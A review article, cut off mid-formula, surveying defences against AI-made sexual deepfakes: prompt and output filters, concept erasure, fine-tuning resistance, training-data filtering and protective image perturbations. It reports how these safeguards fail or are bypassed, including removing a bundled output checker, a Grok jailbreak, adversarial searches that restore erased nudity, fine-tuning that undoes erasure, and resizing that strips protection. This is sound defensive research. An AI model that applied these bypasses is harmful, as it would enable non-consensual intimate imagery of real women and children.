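# Technical defences against sexual deepfakes: filters, concept erasure, image immunization and provenance

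## How sexual deepfakes are made and how services screen for them

A sexual deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image of a real, identifiable person who did not consent to it. Most victims are women and girls. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, begin their history of the practice in December 2017, when Reddit users used a face-swapping model to make dozens of fake nudes of famous women. Technical defences can act at four points. A service can screen users' requests, a developer can change the model, people can protect a photo before they post it, and platforms can mark or detect the finished image.

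People make sexual deepfakes in three main ways. With an editing model, the user uploads a photo of a clothed person, and the model repaints part of it as a naked body. Face-swapping puts the victim's face onto an existing nude picture. The slowest way is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of photos of one person. The resulting model can depict that person in new scenes without an uploaded photo, and its maker can share it. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 such models for download on one platform, with almost 15 million downloads since 2022, according to ASIS International's *Researchers*. Of the models they analysed, 96% targeted identifiable women.

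Most image generators today are diffusion models. In training, the developer mixes random noise into captioned images, and the network learns to estimate the noise. If $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ the noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Generation runs in the opposite direction. The model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, and the text of the prompt steers every estimate. Raw pixels would make this slow, so an image encoder first turns each picture into a compact numerical form, the model works on that, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. An uploaded photo goes through an encoder too, which helps the edited picture keep the original face and pose.

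How much anyone can do about misuse depends on where the model runs. Users reach a hosted model only through its operator's service, so the operator sees every prompt and upload, and can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and change it. Its developer sees none of the requests, and the person running it controls all the code around it.

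### Screening the prompt, the upload and the output

An operator can use safety filters to check the prompt, any photo submitted with it, and the generated picture before the user receives it. These filters are classifiers, separate from the generator, that block anything that scores above a set threshold.

The classifier for prompts is a language network trained on labelled examples. It turns the text into a list of numbers and then into a score for each forbidden category. The test set behind *InGuard* (2026), a study of such guardrails, grades prompts for pornography from 0 to 5, so a filter needs a threshold for refusal. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI's safety documentation describes text classifiers of this general kind for ChatGPT's image requests. Because these classifiers assess the prompt rather than the picture, they can miss a prompt that contains no sexual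 terms but leads to a nude image.

An image classifier can check the uploaded photo for nudity or for signs that the person is a child. This works well against face-swaps, where the user has to supply a nude body. It does little against editing, because a clothed photo looks the same whether the user intends to abuse it or brighten it.

That leaves the output, which is the most informative thing to check and also the most expensive, since the service has already paid for the generation. (*InGuard* tests a cheaper variant in which a detector looks at the half-finished image at an intermediate step.) The best-known output checker came bundled with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight diffusion model from 2022. It passes the finished picture through CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common numerical space, and gets a vector $v$. It then compares $v$ with stored vectors $c_i$ for 17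 sexual concepts, each with its own threshold $t_i$, and blocks the picture if

$$\cos(v, c_i) > t_i \quad \text{for any } i.$$

The checker measures only how close content is to the entries on a fixed list. It does not separately detect bodies or people, so harmful content that is far from every entry gets through.

The checker is also separate from the generator. The audit *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) shows a typical arrangement, in which the program sends the prompt to the model, the model makes the image, and the program then sends the image to the checker. The generator works the same without that last step, so someone who has the code can leave it out. Users of a hosted service cannot, because the service runs the check on its own computers. This is why some developers try to remove nudity from the model itself.

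Hosted services usually use several checks together. *RISE* (2026) reports that an automated attack reached a human-verified success rate of up to 13% against image models from OpenAI and Google that combine prompt classifiers, output moderation and safety training.

Every threshold trades one kind of error against another. Take an invented service that handles 1,000,000 edits, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive edits and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

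| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 abusive edits | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 harmless edits | 9,900 | 980,100 |

Slightly more than half of the 19,400 blocked edits were innocent, even though the filter appears accurate. Tightening it would reduce the number of abusive edits it misses, currently 500, but annoy more users by blocking innocent edits, and loosening it would do the reverse.

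A blocked user can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Independence is a crude assumption, because filters tend to fail repeatedly on the same sort of input. But the calculation suggests that logging matters about as much as the classifier, because an operator who notices ten refusals in a row can suspend the account. Nobody can do that when the model runs on a private computer.

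### Why detecting nudity is not enough

A sexual deepfake depicts a particular person, so a generated nude of nobody in particular is not one. Services that permit adult content therefore need to know who an image is meant to depict.

*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026), written for the watchdog AI Forensics, proposes a test for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A classifier checks whether the output is sexual. A face-recognition model turns the faces in the output and the uploaded photo into vectors, and treats them as a match if the vectors are close enough. An output counts as NCII only if it meets both conditions. Open-source components for both parts already exist, so the test is cheap to build.

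Bouchaud and Faddoul call it a reasonable first filter but concede several gaps. The similarity threshold is arbitrary, and a strict one misses slightly distorted faces while a lax one matches strangers. A standard nudity detector also misses images of clothed women in sexualized poses, which some users in their experiment requested. And if a user generates a celebrity without uploading a photo, there is no face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a celebrity-recognition module for this, but they consider these cases marginal because 96% of the abusive requests in the experiment concerned people who were not public figures.

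That last number may be skewed because the experiment ran on image editors, which are built for altering uploaded photos and would attract few users who wanted to generate a celebrity from text alone. It is also weak evidence about fine-tuned variants, which need no upload either.

Face-matching also cannot establish whether the person pictured has consented to an edit, because the image contains no information about consent. A woman who edits her own photo and a stranger who edits the same photo produce the same match. A service can refuse both or ask for evidence of consent.

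### What happened on real services

The largest known failure of screening happened on a hosted service, where the operator had the means to prevent it. In December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress women in photos that people had posted there. The results appeared directly in the comments, as Ding and colleagues describe. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites an estimated peak of 6,700 images an hour. *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at 3 million sexualized images over 11 days in January, about 23,000 of them with children. Both figures are estimates, and "sexualized" covers more than nudity, so neither is a count of nude images.

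X put the function behind a paywall and on 14 January restricted Grok's image editing, though paying users kept access to the tool. A paywall reduces the number of people who can misuse a model and creates payment records, but it does not check any images. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers at the security firm Mindgard still obtained nude images of women from Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. The article describes generated nudes, not edits of a real person's photo, so the finding is better evidence about Grok's general filtering than about whether the January restriction held.

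Smaller operators often have no filter. Daffalla and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for face-swap apps and found 420, of which they could test 155. Most of the others had no face-swap function, accepted only the developer's own template pictures, were no longer in the store or did not run. In each app, the testers tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures of men and women with light and dark skin. They did not try to trick the app.

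Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) allowed all four swaps, 16 blocked some and 30 blocked all of them. Nude photos are about the easiest images for a classifier to detect, so the developers of the 109 apps probably never installed one. The 16 inconsistent apps evidently had some kind of filter, but eight of them failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. The sample is small, but this result fits earlier findings that nudity detectors perform unevenly across skin tones.

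In Apple's store, 68 of 85 apps (80%) allowed all the swaps, compared with 41 of 70 (58.6%) in Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest this may be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block restricted content, while Apple has no specific rule. Paid apps were not safer, since 61 of the 109 unsafe apps required a purchase, compared with only 9 of the 30 safe ones. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit uploads but completed the swap anyway. None of the store descriptions mentioned undressing people, so a reviewer would have to run these apps to catch them.

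Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lets anyone download them, but it also offers "Spaces", small web programs that run a model in the browser for free. A volunteer writes each Space and Hugging Face hosts it, so screening is possible in principle even though the model is open-weight.

Bouchaud and Semenzin audited the site in the summer of 2026 with three studies. For the first, they collected the most-liked Spaces across 14 generative tasks and used a language model to check the source code of those that output images or video for any moderation. A letter to the company from Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) gives the number of Spaces as nearly 500. For the second, they gave nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces the same plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated photo. For the third, they put up their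 own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and logged visitors' requests for a week. Every visitor got an error message instead of an image.

| Finding | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Code showed moderation of outputs | 3% | nearly 500 Spaces |
| Code showed moderation of prompts or uploads | none | the same Spaces |
| Model undressed the person in the test photo | 7 of 9 | models behind leading image-editing Spaces |
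| Request was sexual | 73% | 1,081 distinct submissions |
| Request sought to undress or sexualize the person in the upload | 83% | sexual requests |
| That person was a woman | 95% | requests to undress or sexualize someone |
| Request targeted a minor | 6.7% | sexual requests |

The August note by Bouchaud and Faddoul gives a different share for children, "up to 4.5% of cases", apparently out of all submissions. If so, the original 6.7% becomes about 4.9%, which explains most of the discrepancy.

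The code review could have missed a filter inside an outside service that a Space calls, and nine models is a small sample. In the week of logged requests, visitors who got an error may have rephrased and tried again, and removing exact duplicates would not remove those attempts. If people with sexual requests retried more often, the 73% is too high. Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that it is a lower bound, because their Spaces carried no sexual label. They also do not know how many of the uploaded photos showed real people. Still, even a large correction would leave a lot of abuse. Multiplying 73% by 83% suggests that about 60% of all requests sought to sexualize someone in an upload. At that share, the hypothetical filter from earlier would miss 30,000 abusive edits in a million requests and wrongly block only 4,000 harmless ones. Inconveniencing innocent users is therefore much less of a concern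 than usual on a service like this.

Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a gap in safeguards among some developers, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform is not technically possible. Bouchaud and Faddoul reply that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces run on one common framework, which lets a program query most of them automatically. They built a system that does this, applied the face-match test and found multiple Spaces that could undress people. This does not fully answer the company's objection, because testing each Space occasionally is a much smaller job than inspecting every request. But it would be enough to find and remove the worst Spaces. Their note gives no error rates to show how many harmless Spaces might also be removed.

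### What the law now requires

The EU now requires many of these systems to have safeguards before they can be sold or offered. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems whose intended purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible measures. The preamble also excludes realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so the ban doesn't cover some of the clothed but sexualized images that a nudity detector misses. It is unclear from the article whether leaving out a bundled checker,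 as anyone can with Stable Diffusion, counts as a "significant" modification.

In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence since 29 June 2026 to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The accused has a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The Act does not prescribe a particular filter, but a developer with no filter would have trouble proving this defence.

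The EU ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable from within the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

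## Removing the ability to generate nudity from a model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its output checker, so a lasting safeguard has to be built into the model's parameters. Developers can either remove nude images from the data before training (training-data filtering) or train on everything and then change the finished model so that it no longer produces nudity (concept erasure). Neither method helps much against face-swapping, where the nude body comes from an existing picture.

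Filtering takes more computation, because the developer has to train the whole model on the reduced collection. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran the old and new versions on 4,703 prompts from a public benchmark and counted the images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 such images and version 2.0 produced 417, a reduction of only 48%. Users also complained that version 2.0's pictures were worse in general, but the computation required makes it hard to retrain the model and check whether filtering was the cause.

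Gandikota and colleagues' own erasure method used 1,000 small training updates to version 1.4 and cut the count by 83%, to 134. Many prompts in the benchmark never mention nudity, so these numbers mostly measure how often a model produces it unasked, and are weaker evidence of how often a user who is trying to get it will succeed.

### How concept erasure works

The method builds on guidance, a technique that diffusion models already use to follow prompts. At each step the model estimates the noise in the image $x$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the prompt, and guidance exaggerates it:

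$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x,c,t) - \epsilon(x,t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Each estimate is a long list of numbers. Suppose that one of them is 0.2 without the word "nudity" and 0.5 with it. The word adds 0.3, and guidance with $\alpha = 2$ would use $0.2 + 2 \times 0.3 = 0.8$. Erasure trains the model to go the other way:

1. The developer copies the finished model and freezes the copy, which serves as a teacher.
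2. The model under edit starts generating an image of the concept and stops partway, which gives a noisy image $x$.
3. The frozen copy estimates the noise in $x$ with the concept and without it.
4. The developer combines the two estimates into a target, $\epsilon(x,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x,c,t) - \epsilon(x,t)]$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.
5. A training update moves the edited model's own estimate, given the concept, towards that target. Then the cycle repeats.

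With the numbers above and $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. After enough updates, the edited model gives roughly −0.1 where it used to give 0.5, so the word "nudity" now steers the image away from nudity. The developer doesn't need a collection of nude pictures, because the frozen copy supplies the training targets.

The target follows from a simple aim, which is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

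$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives $\nabla \log P(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P(x)]$. Replacing these gradients with a diffusion model's noise estimates produces the target in step 4.

The developer also has to choose which layers to train. Cross-attention layers take the prompt as input, while the other layers shape the picture whether or not the prompt names what is in it. To erase a painter's style, Gandikota and colleagues tune only the cross-attention layers, so that the style disappears when a user names the painter and other styles survive. Nudity often appears without being named in the prompt, so to erase it they tune the other layers instead, a variant they call ESD-u. On the benchmark's sexual prompts, with $\eta = 3$,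 an automatic classifier put the average probability that an image was inappropriate at 0.12 after ESD-u, 0.23 after tuning cross-attention and 0.35 for the original model.

A higher $\eta$ removes more nudity but also damages the model's pictures of ordinary objects, which Gandikota and colleagues measured by how often an image classifier could recognize them:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
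|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity and does roughly five times as much damage.

### Whether the concept is really gone

Gandikota and colleagues claim that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". It does leave no separate checker to switch off, but they tested nudity removal on a fixed list of prompts and did not try to restore the concept.

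Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between avoiding a concept and destroying it. Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had also worked on the 2023 method. A model that avoids a concept can still draw it, but no longer does so in response to the usual words. If the concept has been destroyed, the model is unlikely to produce images of it whatever the input. Ordinary prompts don't reveal the difference, because both kinds of model return a normal picture of something else.

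So Lu and colleagues used several probes, of which the most effective was an automated search for inputs that bring the concept back. They applied it to seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives five of them, with the share of images in which a classifier recognized the concept:

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
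| UCE (direct edit of cross-attention) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| RECE (repeated edits of the same kind) | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO (trained against such searches) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent (normal training in reverse) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful on ordinary prompts. After the search, ESD-u rose from 1.0% to 31.8%, which means that much of what it had seemed to erase was still there. STEREO rose only from 0.0% to 6.3%, but it and gradient ascent did far more harm to unrelated concepts. Resistance to one probe also didn't guarantee resistance to another, since STEREO's recovery rate reached 21.2% when the test supplied visual context instead of an altered text input.

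The 2023 claim is therefore wrong about erasure in general, but the exact rates may differ for nudity, because Lu and colleagues tested ten kinds of object, such as golf balls and churches, and three art styles. They also trained ESD for a fifth of the steps used in the original paper, so the full version might be somewhat harder to reverse.

### Nudity tests from 2026

More recent work does test nudity. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, ran older erasure methods on four sets of prompts designed to get nudity out of protected models. A vision-language model judged the images. It could call an image safe, a partial violation or a full violation, and it had a fourth label for pictures that no longer showed anything relevant, such as a recognizable person. Its verdicts on sexual content agreed with those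 of human raters 93% of the time. The ranges below run from the easiest to the hardest set for each method:

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Full violation | Nothing relevant in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33–74% | 0.3–4% |
| ESD | 9–31% | 4–8% |
| UCE | 16–66% | 0.4–4% |
| RECE | 0–16% | 4–46% |

UCE gave almost no protection on three of the four sets. RECE produced no full violations on one set, but nearly half of its pictures there no longer showed anything relevant (last column). An ordinary nudity detector would count those pictures as successes because it finds no nudity in them.

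Park, Lee and Shim (2026) offer an explanation for this sort of damage in *Keep It CALM*. They trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from harmless ones, using the numerical form into which a model converts its prompts. It caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of ordinary harmless ones, but it also flagged 27% of harmless terms on related subjects, such as medical emergencies and combat sports. An intervention broad enough to cover all the unsafe terms will also affect many harmless terms on related subjects. Their analysis covers seven kinds of unsafe content together, so the overlap for nudity alone could be smaller or larger.

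*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts how the model is edited, to keep the output for harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It collects the numerical forms of many harmless prompts, finds the directions those prompts hardly use, and changes the model only along these. On the benchmark Gandikota and colleagues used, detections of nude body parts fell from 560 to 116, compared with 147 for ESD and 98 for RECE, and image quality suffered much less than with either. Against hostile prompts, HOSE did better than RECE on one set and worse on another. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports a larger drop on the same benchmark, from 646 detections to 15, but warns that suppression this strict may affect related harmless subjects.

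The three starting points of 796, 646 and 560 all describe the same unedited model. Papers set the detector's threshold differently, and some count images while others count body parts, so only the relative reductions are comparable, and only roughly. ESD reduced detected nudity by 83% in its own paper and by 74% in Wei and colleagues' test. It did far worse on FLUX, a newer text-to-image model. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), ESD lowered the count from 460 to 375, or 18%, while the best method in the comparison lowered it to 126. FLUX processes text and image together, so it probably has no direct equivalent of the layers that don't use the prompt.

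Most tests also generate only one picture per prompt, from one random starting noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reran prompts that had seemed safe after erasure, each with 20 other starting noises, and nudity came back in some of the pictures. Testing one picture per prompt therefore overstates how much a method has erased, because a user can generate again.

All of these tests cover text-to-image generation, and most use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. *TEA* (2026) and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) extend the nudity tests to versions of Stable Diffusion 3, and *TEA* also tests FLUX. Park and colleagues include OmniGen2, which can edit images, but they evaluate it only as a text-to-image model. The results are therefore weak evidence about current image editors, the kind of model used for the undressing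 requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged. An editor starts from a photo that already supplies the person, the pose and most of the scene. Since visual context helped to bring back erased concepts in Lu and colleagues' experiments, erasure may well be less effective in editors than in models prompted with text alone.

Kil and colleagues and Park and colleagues also propose their own safeguards, which steer the model while it generates and leave its parameters unchanged. Kil and colleagues' method cut full violations to between 1% and 15% on the four hostile sets, better than ESD on every one. Steering suits a hosted model, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out, just as they can leave out an output checker.

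### Making a model resist fine-tuning

Even when erasure changes a model's parameters, users can change them again. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, found that ESD lost its protection within one or two steps of fine-tuning on explicit images. This fits Lu and colleagues' account of avoidance, since a model that still has the knowledge needs very little training to use it again.

Patronus, their reply, has two parts. The first retrains the decoder, which turns the model's compact image into pixels, so that explicit content comes out blank. The decoder then acts as an output filter, and the model can't produce any picture without it. The second part trains the model to resist fine-tuning on explicit images. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy on such images. The developer measures how well the copy can produce explicit content, then adjusts the real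 model so that the same attack would work less well. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize $L(\phi(\theta))$, where $\phi$ is the simulated fine-tuning and $L$ measures how much explicit content the model can produce afterwards. The developer also trains the model on harmless images throughout to preserve its normal abilities.

Human judges found that 1% to 3% of hostile prompts produced explicit content from Patronus without any fine-tuning, compared with 5% to 28% for ESD and 40% to 85% for the unprotected model. Patronus also withstood fine-tuning with up to about 2,000 images and 500 steps. Beyond that, it began to fail and occasionally produced explicit pictures. According to Li and colleagues, Patronus withstood ten times the data and 25 times the computation that earlier defences did.

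That is a large relative gain from a very low base. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a defence for open-weight models should aim to make altering the model about as much work as training one from scratch. Five hundred steps take far less computation than the 150,000 GPU-hours used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0. Patronus would stop a casual attempt and delay a determined one. Li and colleagues accept that no such method can stop an attacker with unlimited resources. Patronus also can't protect the unprotected models that people have already downloaded.

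### Filtering children out of the training data

A model has no hidden knowledge of something it has never seen, so filtering the training data might avoid this problem. Creţu and colleagues tested this idea for images of child sexual abuse. Removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough, since a model that has seen children and adult sexual content separately can combine them. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend removing all images of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

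The first difficulty in removing images of children from training data is detecting them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors, and the best one caught 94% of the images that showed a child. In a collection of billions of pictures, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of images of children. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children, so using it would discard a lot of harmless training data.

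They then trained models from scratch on two public datasets, with and without the filter. Testing for abuse images would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. The filter removes children from the data but leaves glasses, just as the recommended filter would leave adult sexual content. Human raters judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

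To express how much protection filtering gives, Creţu and colleagues count attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the number needed for a probability of at least $\alpha$ of one success is the smallest $n$ with

$$1 - (1-r)^n \geq \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 95\%$, the filtered models needed at most 12 prompts, which corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt. Successes were rarer than without the filter, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. But after fine-tuning on ordinary images of children, the filtered models needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered ones. When the models were instead fine-tuned on photos of one particular child, the case closest to a deepfake, filtering made no significant difference.

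A perfect detector would not have solved this. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model couldn't draw the character from any description they tried, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

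Filtering also had side effects. On one dataset, the filtered model was worse at generating playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds contain children, so the filter removed them. Prompts for "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce young women. Standard measures of overall image quality mostly did not detect these changes.

Glasses are an imperfect proxy for sexual content, since a model may combine them with children more or less easily. The models were also small by commercial standards, although Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because more images of children would get past the filter.

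The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, $n$, is also useful for judging the other defences. On the hardest of Kil and colleagues' prompt sets, full violations fell from 74.2% of images for the unedited model to 31.1% after ESD. If attempts were independent, that would raise $n$ only from 3 to 9, which is hardly an obstacle. A stronger defence that cut success from 25% to 1% per attempt would raise it from 11 to 299. That is a major improvement on a hosted service that logs requests, but on a private computer the extra 288 attempts take little more than time.

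## Protecting a photo before it is posted

An abuser who picks an unprotected model avoids every safeguard described so far, but still needs a photo of the victim. Immunization puts the defence in the photo. The owner adds a faint pattern that people hardly notice but that makes AI editing fail. (A watermark alters pixels too, but it serves to identify an image later.)

The owner first has to choose which editing software to defend against, because a protective pattern exploits the way particular software processes an image. A program then computes the pattern within a set limit on visibility and adds it to a copy of the photo. The owner checks that edits of the protected copy fail, then posts that copy and keeps the original private.

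### How PhotoGuard computes the pattern

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which later methods are compared against. It relies on a known weakness of neural networks, whose output can change drastically in response to tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image.

PhotoGuard comes in two versions. The simpler one, the encoder attack, targets the image encoder, which turns the photo into the numbers the editor works on. If $x$ is the photo, $\delta$ the pattern and $E$ the encoder, the program looks for

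$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{grey}}\|^2,$$

where $z_{\text{grey}}$ is the encoder's output for a plain grey image. The condition under the minimum is the visibility limit: no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Salman and colleagues set it at 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 104 and 136. The program works out how to nudge each value so that the encoder's output moves towards grey, makes a small change, trims anything over the limit, and repeats this 200 times.

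The protected photo looks almost unchanged to a person, but the editing model receives something close to a grey rectangle. The model still follows the prompt, so when Salman and colleagues edited a protected photo of two men at a tennis match into a wedding picture, they got two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

The diffusion attack therefore targets the whole editing process, $f$, and pushes the finished edit towards a chosen image, such as a grey one:

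$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2.$$

The wedding suits disappeared with this version. This version needs much more memory, because the program has to trace each pixel's effect through the repeated denoising steps. Salman and colleagues had enough memory to trace only a few of those steps.

They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 60 edits, comparing each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the original. One measure was SSIM, which scores structural similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures. The average was 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the diffusion attack. Random noise of the same strength scored 0.75 even though it left the edits looking almost the same, so 0.75 is the right baseline. Both versions clearly changed the edits. But a low SSIM only means that two edits differ, and the edit of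 a protected photo can still show a convincing naked body.

### Tests against undressing

For three years, researchers mostly tested such patterns on harmless edits, like putting a person in a new setting. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) ran the first test against undressing. They applied PhotoGuard's encoder attack and three later methods to 648 photos of clothed adults, all AI-generated because undressing real people for research would itself be harmful. They scored each result from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete protection, based on a nudity detector and the amount of exposed skin.

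An editor of this kind repaints only a selected region, and all four methods take an assumed region as input when they compute the pattern. The table gives scores for patterns computed for the body region:

| Protection | Editor repaints exactly the assumed region | Editor repaints a slightly larger region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
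| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |

PhotoGuard was no better than no protection. DiffVax did somewhat better when the edited region matched the one the owner had guessed, but it added obvious noise to the photo. Only AdvPaint worked well, and only when the guess was exact. As the edited region grew further, AdvPaint's score dropped to 0.28, compared with 0.11 for unprotected photos. Editing software often enlarges the region by default to smooth the edges, so these defences can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat them.

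The patterns did damage the faces. PhotoGuard cut the similarity between the edited face and the original from 0.60 to 0.10. Qiwei and colleagues don't count this as a success, even though a sexual deepfake has to depict an identifiable person, because the abuser still has the original photo, including the face. They also warn that the patterns can cause the detectors to miss nudity, in which case the protection is even weaker than the table suggests.

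SSIM had almost no correlation with protection from nudity (−0.18), so PhotoGuard's original result is very weak evidence about sexual deepfakes. The new test covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Qiwei and colleagues expect worse results on other editors because each pattern is specific to one model.

Academic researchers can't run the equivalent test for children. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that only law enforcement can legally generate sexual abuse images of children in the US, and that it may lack the budget or technical expertise to test AI models.

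### How shrinking a photo removes the pattern

A pattern also has to survive any processing the photo goes through before it reaches the editor. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, protected 100 portraits, compressed them and halved their width and height. One method, DF-RAP, was designed to withstand compression by social networks. Before this processing, edits of its protected photos had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.51 with edits of the originals, where 1 means identical. Afterwards the similarity rose to 0.88, so most of the protection was gone. Another method, FaceLock, lost less protection, with SSIM rising from 0.52 to 0.60. Sun and colleagues worry that testing one change at a time gives users a false sense of security.

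Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, explain why shrinking a photo does so much damage to its protection. People typically share photos of 10 megapixels or more, and editors first reduce them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. If the editor divides the width and height by $s$, each new pixel is roughly an average of $s^2$ old ones. Neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to be alike, so averaging preserves the picture. But a fine protective pattern raises one pixel and lowers the next, so averaging mostly cancels it out.

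For a pattern spread evenly over all levels of detail, the share of its energy (the average squared change per pixel) that survives is

$$\frac{1}{s^2}.$$

Reducing a 12-megapixel photo to 1 megapixel ($s^2 = 12$) leaves about a twelfth of the perturbation's energy. A typical change of 4 in colour value shrinks to $4/\sqrt{12}$, or about 1.2. Some of what remains also has little effect, because editing models respond mainly to coarse patterns and hardly at all to the finest detail they receive.

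An obvious answer is to use coarser patterns. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) blurs the pattern by different amounts in different parts of the photo, so that the pattern's mix of coarse and fine detail resembles the photo's own. After the most damaging of several clean-up methods, BlurGuard kept 93% of its effect, while earlier methods kept 38% to 48%. Those percentages overstate BlurGuard's advantage, because its effect was weaker to begin with. PhotoGuard's disruption score fell from 202 to 92 and BlurGuard's from 116 to 108, which left BlurGuard 17% ahead.

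The difficulty with any fixed degree of coarseness is that the owner doesn't know how far the editor will shrink the photo. A pattern computed for one size works best near that size. Averaging over many random sizes helps, but leaves the largest reductions poorly protected. The method that Guo and colleagues propose, SRIM, instead tries to maximize the protection at whichever size is weakest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{s}\; D_s(\delta),$$

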